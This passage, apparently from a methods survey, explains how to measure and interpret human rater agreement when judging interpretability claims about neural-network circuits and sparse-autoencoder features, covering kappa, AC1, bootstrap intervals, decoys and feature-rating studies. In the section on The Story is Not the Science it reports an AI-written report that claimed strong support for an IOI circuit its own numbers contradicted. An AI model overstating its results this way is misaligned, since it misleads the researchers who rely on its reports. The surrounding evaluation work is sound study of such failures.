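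Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive when raters answer independently at random, provided they favour the same answer. Two raters who each accepted 85% of claims without reading them would have an expected kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.66. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that the Landis and Koch labels for kappa don't apply to AC1.

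The choice of coefficient can determine whether agreement appears to have improved. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four language models check 15,600 company filings for numerical limits in loan agreements. When Gun counted the attachments as well as the main text, the share of filings each model flagged rose by about three percentage points, and disagreement between models hardly changed. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models.

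Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer beside it. They also recommend checking agreement on positive and negative answers separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of claims both raters accept, divided by their total number of acceptances. For the generous pair, this is 150 ÷ 170, or 0.88, while negative agreement, calculated the same way from rejections, is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. For the balanced pair, both figures are 0.80. With yes-or-no verdicts, these two numbers are probably more useful than any single coefficient, because they show which answer the raters disagree on more.

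Readers can also use raw counts to find calculation errors. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, not 0, unless every answer was the same, in which case kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

### How uncertain kappa is

Human studies of explanations are small, so their estimates of kappa are imprecise. The table shows what the approximate 95% confidence interval for each of the two pairs of raters would be if they had judged different numbers of claims, with their ratings in the same proportions. The intervals come from the standard large-sample formula.

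| Claims judged | Generous pair (κ = 0.22) | Balanced pair (κ = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.13 to 0.56 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| 100 | −0.03 to 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.02 to 0.41 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

With 50 claims, the balanced pair's agreement could be anything from "fair" to "almost perfect". Skewed answers increase the uncertainty, because kappa then depends on a few rejections. In the trial classifications by Zec and colleagues, the interval around the kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1. For the 40 features in *From Input to Output*, the interval around 0.83 is roughly 0.64 to 1.

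Zapf and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for calculating confidence intervals for kappa. The researcher draws items at random from the study, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, keeping all the ratings for each item drawn. The researcher then recalculates kappa, repeats the process about 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In their simulations, the usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that missed the true value far too often, even with 1,000 items. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, especially with 200 items.

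The bootstrap, like the large-sample formula, assumes that the items are independent. That assumption fails when one feature or circuit yields several judgements. Khan and colleagues had two people score 68 descriptions of circuit components, and kappa was 0.83. The descriptions came from four language models that each described the same 17 components, and those components belonged to only ten circuits. If one circuit is confusing, the raters may disagree about every description of its components. In the extreme case, where the raters agree on either all or none of the descriptions for each circuit, the study has only ten independent observations, and the correct interval is about 2.6 times as wide as one calculated from 68.

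The remedy is to resample whole circuits, each with all its judgements, which changes the interval but not kappa itself. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* likewise resamples patients in medical scan studies and keeps each patient's lesions together, because the patients are a random sample from a larger population and the lesions within a patient are not. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* resamples whole conversations with an AI assistant. With only ten circuits, even this interval is rough, and a study would gain more from adding circuits than from collecting more judgements on the ones it has.

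### Agreement on a false answer

Suppose a feature is active on every four-digit number. Researchers show two raters twenty activating examples from a history encyclopaedia, where nearly every four-digit number is a year. Both raters accept the claim that the feature detects years, so they agree with each other even though the claim is false.

Agreement formulas don't include the correct answers, so they can't detect when raters agree on a wrong one. The balanced pair agreed on 80 claims and disagreed on 20, and exactly one of them was right on each of those 20. If they were right about all 80 others, their average accuracy is 90%, and if they were wrong about all 80, it is 10%. Kappa is 0.60 either way. The disagreements mean this pair can't average more than 90%, but high agreement doesn't guarantee even moderate accuracy.

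Gun gives a general proof that comparing raters cannot reveal errors they all share. The proof treats each rater's answer as the truth plus an error shared by all raters and an individual error. Comparing two raters cancels the truth and the shared error, leaving only the individual errors. To see how much this mattered, Gun had two other language models read a sample of the filings in full. An estimated 5% of the filings in which all four original models had found no limit did contain one. All 16 misses in the main sample came from rules that the models shared, such as which passages they received. The proof also applies to people, though they may share fewer errors than language models do.

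### Merging the verdicts

A study that needs one answer per claim has to combine its raters' verdicts. Majority vote and taking the lower score are fixed rules, so their effects can be calculated. The table extends the earlier example of a rater who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and assumes that raters make errors independently.

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | An acceptance multiplies the odds of truth by |
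|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 10% | 8.6 |
| Lower score of two | 64% | 4% | 16 |

Majority vote reduces both kinds of error. Khan and colleagues used it when three people rated descriptions of a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. Taking the lower of two raters' scores is stricter, because a claim passes only if both raters accept it, but over a third of true claims then fail. Khan and colleagues chose this method for their main benchmark because they judged that crediting a wrong claim about a mechanism does more harm than under-crediting an incomplete one. That is reasonable when other researchers will build on the claim, but greater disagreement between the raters also lowers the merged scores. Their two raters agreed much less about whether a proposed experiment properly tested a hypothesis (kappa of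 0.37) than about the descriptions, so low merged scores for the experiments partly reflect disagreement about what counts as a proper test.

Some researchers use a statistical model, such as Dawid and Skene's, to estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weight the verdicts accordingly. This method cannot detect errors that the raters share, because it uses only their verdicts. When Gun fitted such a model, it estimated a less than 0.01% chance that a filing contained a limit if none of the four models acting as raters had flagged one, but reading such filings put the figure at 5%.

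Discussion can bring in new information, for example when one rater has noticed an activating example that the other overlooked. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two annotators judged items separately, settled their differences by consensus and used the result as the gold standard. The paper reports agreement from before the discussion, which is the right figure because reaching consensus makes agreement complete. *Trace2Eval* (2026) separately reports the raters' agreement with each other and with the final adjudicated answer. However, a confident or senior rater may simply prevail in discussion. Discussion also usually covers only the items on which raters differed, so shared errors go unexamined. Gun's results suggest also reviewing a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, with fuller evidence than the raters first had.

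The last option is to keep the raters' answers separate. Menzner and Leidner note that disagreement in subjective tasks may reflect real differences of interpretation and can be worth preserving. If three raters say a feature detects dates and two say it detects historical events, a majority vote records "dates" and discards evidence that the examples fit both descriptions. A researcher who keeps the split can look for texts that fit only one description, such as a dated invoice or an account of a battle that gives no date.

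## Accepting or rejecting a claimed circuit

Raters who disagree about a circuit may be judging different things, whereas raters who disagree about whether a feature detects dates or historical events are judging the same thing. One rater may reject a circuit because a single component doesn't belong, while another accepts it because the overall explanation is right. To find out what the raters disagree about, researchers have to split the explanation into separate claims and ask about each one.

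### Four claims in one circuit

Llama-3-8B can complete "A+B+C=" when the letters stand for whole numbers up to 100. Khan and colleagues studied ten of its components on 99 such sums, all of which the model gets right. One of the ten, an attention head in layer 16, supposedly carries the first number to the final position, where the model produces its answer. An account of the whole circuit makes four kinds of claim:

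- **Membership:** the head contributes to the answer. When the researchers set its output at the final position to zero, accuracy fell from 100% to 19%.
- **Role:** the head carries the first number. It gives that number 98% of its attention on average, and when the researchers patched in its activity from a sum with a different first number, the model gave the answer to that other sum 98% of the time.
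- **Connection:** the head gets its information from the first number's position. Cutting only that link lowered accuracy to 10%, while cutting the link to the second or third number had no effect.
- **Sufficiency:** the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. No experiment on one head can show this. It takes a test of the whole circuit, with the activity outside it replaced.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. This definition covers which parts belong to the circuit and how they connect, but not what they do, so two people could agree on an entire circuit and disagree about what every part of it does.

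In practice the claims are often mixed together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* summarises the published account of the IOI circuit, which includes four "S-inhibition heads" that attend to the second mention of the repeated name and steer a later group, the "name mover heads", away from copying it. This description combines a claim about the heads' role, attending to the repeated name, with a claim about their connection to the name mover heads. A rater who has seen only where the heads attend has evidence only for the role, but a single "accept" would cover both claims.

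### What the rater needs to see

| Claim | Evidence to show | Grounds for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Accuracy after ablating the component, alone and together with possible backups | Accuracy holds up in every case |
| Role | What the component responds to, and how the output changes after patching | The output doesn't change in the way the role predicts |
| Connection | The effect of cutting this link and, for comparison, other links | Cutting other links has the same effect |
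| Sufficiency | The circuit's answers beside the full model's, the values that replaced everything else, and results for random circuits of the same size | The answers differ, or random circuits do as well |

Models often have backup components, so ablating one component may not reveal its role. Another head in the Llama circuit carries the third number, but ablating it alone has no effect. After Khan and colleagues disabled two stronger heads that carry the same number, ablating this one cut accuracy from 41% to 12%. A rater who saw only the single ablation would wrongly conclude that the head isn't part of the circuit.

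A rater can just as easily accept a component that the circuit barely needs. The logit lens shows which words a component's output would favour if it were the model's final output. The last of the circuit's MLPs (layers that process each position separately) looks important under the logit lens, because the right answer is among its top five candidates for 57% of the sums. Yet removing it (ablation) lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. A rater who saw the logit lens result without the ablation result would probably accept that this MLP writes the answer.

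*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching can run in two directions. Putting a value from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary, while putting the normal value into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. The result of one test doesn't establish the result of the other, so the rater needs to know which one the researchers ran.

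Claims about a circuit's connections are the easiest to accept by accident. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that aren't part of the proposed circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the proposed connections. A good score on the looser test supports the choice of components but is very little evidence for the connections between them.

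For circuits made of features, the rater may be looking at an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active feature influenced others on one prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents software for making and inspecting these graphs. Clicking on a feature shows the features that most influenced it, those it most influenced, its activating examples and the output words it promotes. The user can then change the feature's value and rerun the model. But the software holds the model's attention fixed when it calculates the arrows between features, so the graph often leaves out whatever made the model attend to one word and not another. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that connection.

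### What "partial" adds and hides

Khan and colleagues let raters call a role description correct, partial or wrong. In one partial case, an AI agent correctly said that the aggregator head in the letter-counting model computes the fraction of x's from earlier positions, but wrongly added that it attends preferentially to the x's. The head attends to all earlier positions equally.

The error is more serious than "partial" might suggest, because the description gives the right result but a method that wouldn't produce it. For the letters x, a, c, x, averaging the indicator's marks (1, 0, 0, 1) equally gives the right answer, 1/2. A head that attended only to the x's would average just the two 1s and get 1. Even a mild preference for the x's would make the average too high.

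A middle option is still useful, because calling this description wrong would rate it the same as one that describes a different function altogether. But Khan and colleagues also use "partial" for descriptions that are vague or incomplete. Everything in an incomplete description can be true, so a researcher can build on it, but a false detail will mislead anyone who relies on it. Averaging the ratings loses still more information. On the Llama circuit, GPT-5.4's ten descriptions were six correct, three partial and one wrong, which averages 0.75 if "partial" counts half. Seven correct, one partial and two wrong would give the same average.

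Splitting the description into separate claims removes most of the problem, because the rater can then accept "averages marks from earlier positions" and reject "attends preferentially to x's". Offering "can't tell from this evidence" as a separate answer would also help, because otherwise a rater who is unsure about a claim and one who thinks it half true may both choose "partial".

### Checking a claim against a known answer

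The most detailed human ratings of circuit explanations come from AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark by Khan and colleagues. It contains 84 small circuits with 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads). The models come from InterpBench, so each component's true role is known. The researchers sorted these roles into five categories, such as "indicator" and "aggregator".

They then built an agent that receives a circuit and has to explain it. For each component the agent makes observations, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it, with up to three attempts. Finally it picks a category, describes the role and says what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

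| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role category correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task description correct | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Validation plan, rated by people (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

LLM judges scored the role and task descriptions for the full benchmark. To check those judges, two computer science graduate students with machine-learning experience rated the 68 role descriptions, which cover 17 components in 10 tasks, and 40 task descriptions. The raters worked independently and didn't know which model had produced which output. They also rated the agents' validation plans, the experiments the agents proposed to test their hypotheses. An earlier round had covered more components but only two of the models.

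| What the raters judged | Reference answer to compare it with? | Kappa, four models | Kappa, earlier round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role description | Yes | 0.83 (68 outputs) | 0.80 (110) |
| Task description | Yes | 0.96 (40) | 0.96 (62) |
| Validation plan | No | 0.37 (68) | 0.46 (110) |

The raters didn't know which model they were rating, but they read the true role before judging a role description and the true task before judging a task description. They then decided whether the two short texts meant the same thing. They did this consistently, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.96, which is what Khan and colleagues needed to check the LLM judges. These kappas don't measure whether people would agree about whether a role is true from attention weights and ablation results alone.

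The validation plans come closer to that situation. The raters knew the task and each component's category, but they had no model answer showing what a good experiment would look like. The researchers' example of a partial plan proposed ablating the aggregator and checking whether the effect varied with the fraction of x's. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to all earlier positions or mainly to the x's. To notice that, a rater has to think of a rival explanation and work out whether the experiment could rule it out, and the raters agreed much less often on such questions. Some of the difference in kappa could come from how unevenly they used the three scores, but the high figures still shouldn't be assumed to hold for judgements of evidence.

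Raters judged only whether an experiment would test the hypothesis, not what its result meant, so even the plan ratings don't show whether a claim is true. One researcher separately judged whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and found that 16 of 17 fully did for each of the three strongest models. But that researcher worked alone and could see the true roles.

A good guess also scores as well as a tested explanation here. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the tasks but not their step-by-step procedure. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the circuit in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

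### Judging on the evidence alone

Raters usually have only experimental results to go on when judging a circuit in an ordinary model, and very few studies have tested how well they do this. There seems to be no published study in which several experts accept or reject the same circuit claims on evidence alone, with decoys included to measure their mistakes.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest study to a test of how people accept or reject claimed circuits. Three of the researchers examined 30 interpretability projects, several of which proposed circuits. AI agents had carried out 20 of the projects and people the other ten. The three researchers had each project's report, code and data, and filled in pass-or-fail checklists with items such as whether the conclusions matched the results. They spent an average of 2.2 hours on each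 project and found 87 failures in total. An automated evaluator that could run the code found 67 of these and another 51 that the researchers had missed.

Some of the failures concerned the central claim. One AI-written report said its results strongly supported the proposed IOI circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. The expert wrote only that the justification was insufficient. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, and the experts again objected to the justification in general terms, without mentioning that figure. The automated evaluator cited the numbers in both cases.

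So experts with two hours and all the files can overlook a number that should decide the matter, which is a good reason to show them such numbers directly. Only one expert reviewed each project, so it is unknown how often experts would agree with each other. The experts later rated the evaluator's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they could see its reasons by then and may have found them persuasive. Bai and colleagues also warn that pass-or-fail checklists are brittle when the evidence is mixed.

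Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, asked annotators about images rather than circuits. They built attribution graphs for FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and used them to predict how changing certain features would affect the images. Annotators compared images generated with and without the change and answered a fixed question about each pair, without knowing which intervention had produced it. In the five experiments with three annotators, pairwise kappa was 0.71 to 0.80. Because the annotators never saw the graph, its plausibility couldn't sway them. However, the experiments tested only the graph's predictions about the image, and several different graphs might have led to the same predictions.

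Researchers have also compared circuit annotations without asking anyone to accept or reject the circuit. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher can take one to two hours to sort the features of one attribution graph into named groups. They had a language model do the sorting and compared its groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. Another language model was given each group's description and had to pick the one feature among ten that belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This suggests that the automatic groups are coherent and well described, but it doesn't show that either set of groups correctly describes the computation.

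In that study, people judged membership in a few cases. The automatic method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", for 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. The researchers inspected the other three graphs and found suitable features in two. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, but they inspected only the graphs where the method had found no group, so they couldn't detect groups that the method had identified wrongly.

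### What decoys are worth

Suppose raters accept 90% of true claims about circuits and 30% of decoys, and half the claims are true. Out of 200 claims, they accept 90 true ones and 30 decoys, so an accepted claim is 75% likely to be true. If two raters judge every claim and err independently, both accept 81 of the true claims (100 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 9 of the decoys (100 × 0.3 × 0.3). A claim that both accept is then 90% likely to be true.

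That gain depends on the raters being fooled by different claims:

| Who accepts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Both, independent errors | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Both, half of each rater's false acceptances are claims that fool everyone | 81% | 18% | 82% |
| Both, the same false claims fool both | 81% | 30% | 73% |

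In the last row, the second rater makes the result slightly worse, because the pair rejects more true claims than one rater would and catches no extra false ones. If the two raters always gave identical verdicts, the figure would go back to 75%. Researchers can use decoys to find out which row a study is in, by counting how often both raters accept the same decoy. Without decoys, it is hard to tell a pair that accepts nearly everything from a pair judging excellent explanations.

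*GRAFT* (2026) has this problem. It presents a method for writing rules that summarise which input features a graph neural network relies on. Annotators gave the rules more than 4 out of 5 for accuracy on every dataset, while kappa was close to zero. The paper attributes the low kappa to the rules being uniformly good, but these results could also have come from annotators who gave high marks to any fluent rule. Testing rules based on shuffled features would have helped distinguish these possibilities, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't include any.

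A decoy has to be plausible to be useful. Researchers could swap the roles of two components, reverse an arrow, call a backup head the main one, or add a component that looks important under the logit lens but has almost no effect, like the Llama MLP. They also have to make sure the decoy is false, because swapping the descriptions of two heads that do the same job would produce another true claim.

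Using only a few decoys makes the estimate imprecise. If raters accept 6 out of 20, the 95% interval for the rate at which they accept decoys runs from about 15% to 52%, so the 75% in the example could be anywhere from 63% to 86%. With 30 acceptances out of 100 decoys, that range would narrow to 69% to 80%. Decoys measure only how often raters accept false claims, so researchers also need some claims known to be true, for instance from InterpBench.

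Researchers can estimate what share of the real claims are true from the rates at which raters accept claims known to be true and claims known to be false. If those rates are 90% and 30%, and raters accept 72% of the real claims, the estimate is (0.72 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. This is probably too high, because a false claim among the real ones has already convinced the researchers who proposed it, so it is likely to be harder to spot than one made up for the study.

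### When several circuits fit

Anyone who asks "Is this the circuit for the task?" assumes that there is only one. Méloux and colleagues had shown that this assumption can be false in tiny networks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found much the same in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main task was copying, in which the model should produce "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, and added a mixed control. They ran an automated search three times in each model for each band and for the control, which gave 75 circuits.

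The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, although the circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rare words and different connections for different bands. Connections that the search had found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections common to most bands kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

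To check whether their tests were too weak to detect specialisation, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. The same tests found a difference in function in those six models. For copying, the tests could still have missed an advantage of around one or two percentage points, and they didn't examine individual features or positions in the text.

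A better yes-or-no question is "Do these connections reproduce the model's answers on this kind of prompt when every other connection carries values from other prompts?" More than one circuit can pass this test. If a researcher claims that rare and common words have different mechanisms, the rater should ask whether each circuit works better on its own words than on the other's, because different diagrams aren't enough to show that the mechanisms differ. For a single connection, the rater can ask whether most repeated searches found it. Bayat Makou and colleagues advise keeping only connections that meet this standard.

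This also affects the choice of decoys. If the decoy is a circuit from a second search and both circuits work, a rater who accepts both is right, but the study would count one acceptance as a mistake.

### When the circuit is right and the model is wrong

A circuit can also pass the sufficiency test by doing the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits with models separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. When they replaced the activity outside each circuit with averages, the published circuit and three found by automated methods matched 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors.

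The figures for the published circuit were 99.5% and 15.2%. Because the model rarely makes errors, the circuit agrees with it almost 99% of the time overall, and a rater who saw only that number would have no reason to reject the circuit. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half the errors. The circuit reproduces fewer because it usually gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one.

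The gap may partly arise because errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance might reverse. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the errors with right answers that were equally close. The gap narrowed in several other tasks but persisted for every IOI circuit. Not every circuit shows the gap, though. On a task about completing documentation for computer code, one automatically found circuit matched 69% of the model's errors and 66% of its right answers.

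The published IOI circuit omits some heads that help reproduce the model's errors. Restoring the outputs of certain omitted heads, at 63 combinations of head and position, raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind typically reached 29%. A rater who had excluded those heads because the circuit gets the right answers without them would have been wrong about the model's behaviour as a whole.

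The original circuit could be defended as an account only of how the model succeeds. A rater can fairly accept that claim if the question is limited to it: "On prompts the model answers correctly, does this circuit give the same answer?" For the broader claim that the circuit explains the model's behaviour on the task, the rater also needs to ask, "When the model is wrong, does the circuit give the same wrong answer?" Each question needs its own figures, with the number of prompts behind them. Zhang and colleagues regard matching errors as necessary but not sufficient for explaining the model's behaviour.

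Errors can also help raters choose between circuits that otherwise look equally good. One automated circuit matched 99.1% of the right answers, almost the same as the published circuit, but it matched more of the errors (41.7%), so a rater might reasonably prefer it for studying mistakes. It is also far larger, with 6,498 connections, so the rater might prefer the published circuit for understanding how the task normally works.

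The missing heads sometimes point to an influence that the explanation left out. Zhang and colleagues took 137 errors that their enlarged circuit reproduced and the original didn't. They replaced what the added heads read from the sentence's object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", with what those heads would have read from "snack". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. A rater could accept this as evidence that the object affects which name the circuit chooses, but a claim about which aspect of the object's meaning matters would need another experiment.

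## Judging whether a feature is clear and a description fits it

A circuit diagram made of features depends on the labels people give those features. An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" means little if the "Texas" feature has no single meaning or if its label is wrong. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". This feature is clear, because anyone can see that the words are misspelt, but a rater who labelled it "words about correspondence" would still be describing it wrongly. A feature that is active on unrelated texts is unclear, and no short description of it can be right.

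Researchers can rewrite a bad description, but fixing an unclear feature usually means retraining the SAE. Many studies ask raters a single question, roughly "How interpretable is this feature?", so a low rating doesn't show whether the feature was unclear or the description was bad.

### Yes, maybe or no

By 2024, researchers were designing new kinds of SAE. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE, which calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. It matched the accuracy of a standard SAE with about half as many features active at once. The researchers ran a rating study to check whether the new features were harder for people to understand than the old ones.

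For each feature, a rater looked at activating examples and decided whether some explanation accounted for the feature's behaviour, especially on the strongest examples. The rater wrote down any explanation they found and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether the feature was interpretable. The study didn't score the written explanations, so its results are about whether features are clear, not whether any description fits them.

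The raters saw the features in random order, without knowing which SAE, layer or part of the layer each came from. This blinding matters because a rater who hopes the new method works may rate its features more generously. The blinding was incomplete because a debugging problem meant that the raters judged features from the attention layers of one model, Gemma-7B, separately, so they knew where those features came from. They still didn't know which came from Gated SAEs, so this probably favoured neither kind of SAE.

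Blinding also can't stop a rater from seeing a pattern that means nothing. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. The Gated SAE study didn't include random directions, so it could compare two kinds of SAE but couldn't establish what share of either kind's features were meaningful.

The comparison was well designed because each Gated feature was paired with a standard feature from the same place in the same model, and the same person judged both. In Pythia-2.8B, five raters each judged one pair from each of 15 places in the model, for a total of 150 features. Seven raters did the same for 192 features from Gemma-7B, with one of them judging twice as many as the others. Pairing removes differences in raters' strictness from the comparison. If a strict rater gives the standard feature "No" and the Gated one "Maybe", while a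 generous rater gives "Maybe" and "Yes", both record an improvement of one step.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. The Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average over the 171 pairs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). So the Gated features are unlikely to be noticeably less clear, and they may or may not be clearer. The researchers likewise called them "at least comparable". The advantage was 0.40 for features from MLP outputs and close to zero elsewhere, but this was one of several breakdowns of the same data, so the result would need to be confirmed in another study.

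Because only one person rated each feature, the researchers could not calculate how far the raters agreed. Further tests gave weak evidence that some raters were stricter than others, and the researchers acknowledged that a significant part of the judgement was subjective.

Later in 2024 the same group compared three kinds of SAE, including a new one called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own threshold for becoming active. It used 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering the three kinds at three layers, three sites within each layer and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE, which gave 405 ratings. This time the raters saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths and answered whether the feature had mostly one meaning. Both changes make a "Yes" less likely, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

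All three kinds received similar ratings, but with 135 ratings each, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points in the share of "Yes" answers. Unlike the human study, a separate automated test included an SAE with random weights as a control, which scored markedly worse than the trained SAEs but still above zero.

### A rating out of 100

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate the interpretability of neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. Some were a random sample, and the others were the 30 with the largest estimated influence on each of two tasks: making a verb agree with its subject, and telling professors from nurses by their biographies.

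| How the researchers chose the items | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influential in verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influential in the biography task | 36.0 | 81.5 |

The top row gives the fair comparison between neurons and SAE features, with a gap of 20 points. The 81.5 figure is unrepresentative of SAE features in general because many features in the biography circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to recognise.

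Marks and colleagues call their raters "crowdworkers", but the raters were machine-learning researchers from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI safety training programme. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. They don't report how many people took part or whether the raters knew which items were neurons. Hiding which items were neurons might not have worked, because a neuron's activity can be negative while an SAE feature's normally can't, and a researcher might recognise the difference.

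The raters also wrote a description of each item. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described the subject of the examples, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. A rater who does this can give a clear feature a high score for interpretability and still describe it wrongly.

In the same paper, the researchers tested their own judgement of features more strictly. They trained a classifier on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did. They then inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. On a balanced set that included female professors and male nurses, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to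 chance.

Choosing 55 features automatically, using gender labels that the researchers hadn't used, did no better than the researchers' own choices. This is good evidence that the researchers could tell which features concerned gender. It is weaker evidence that their finer descriptions were accurate, because they would have made the same decision whether they described a feature as "female names" or "words in biographies of women".

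### Choosing between two images

Unlike ratings, answers to some tasks about features can be marked right or wrong. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) adapted one such task from experimental psychology in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They studied feature maps in the image classifier Inception V1. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image.

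In the main version, a participant saw nine images that activated a feature map most strongly and nine that activated it most weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and the participant had to choose the one that also activated the feature map strongly. Someone who guessed would be right half the time. Participants reported how confident they were and learned the right answer after each choice.

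The researchers mainly wanted to test synthetic images, which a program generates to activate a feature map as strongly as possible. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. They also answered faster with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. When they saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image.

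Experts did no better than lay people, so this task may not need experts. Feature maps that the researchers had picked as especially interpretable did slightly better than random ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two comparisons come from experiments with only 23 and 10 participants, so they can't rule out modest differences.

The 92% is close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues took the photographs from the two extremes of activation to give participants the best chance. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) simulated a harder version of the task, using a measure of image similarity in place of people. Accuracy fell as the new images activated the neuron or direction less extremely. People would probably do worse too, but how much worse is uncertain, because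 the simulation matched human choices only moderately well even in the early layers of a network, where it worked best.

Borowski and colleagues didn't include random directions either. A high score therefore shows that the examples help people predict extreme responses, but not that a feature map is more meaningful than a random direction.

### Spotting the intruder

Another task with a known correct answer comes from work on topic models, programs that group words that tend to occur together. In 2009, Chang and colleagues showed people several words from one topic plus a word that didn't belong, and asked them to find the intruder, which stands out if the topic is coherent.

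Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted this to SAE features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. A rater sees five short passages. Four activate the feature, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other features. The words that activate the feature are highlighted, and the intruder has about as many highlighted words, chosen at random. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, which the rater doesn't know. A rater who guessed would pick the intruder 20% of the time.

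Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Their accuracy was 78% on the strongest activations and lower on weaker ones, but well above chance.

Using the researchers as raters is less worrying here than in a rating study, because wanting the SAE to do well doesn't help anyone find the intruder. The scores for individual features are rough because the raters usually saw only 10 to 20 sets per feature, and 8 correct out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The highlighting may also make the task a little too easy. If the real highlights fall on nouns and the random ones on "the" and "of", a rater can pick out the intruder without recognising what the other passages have in common.

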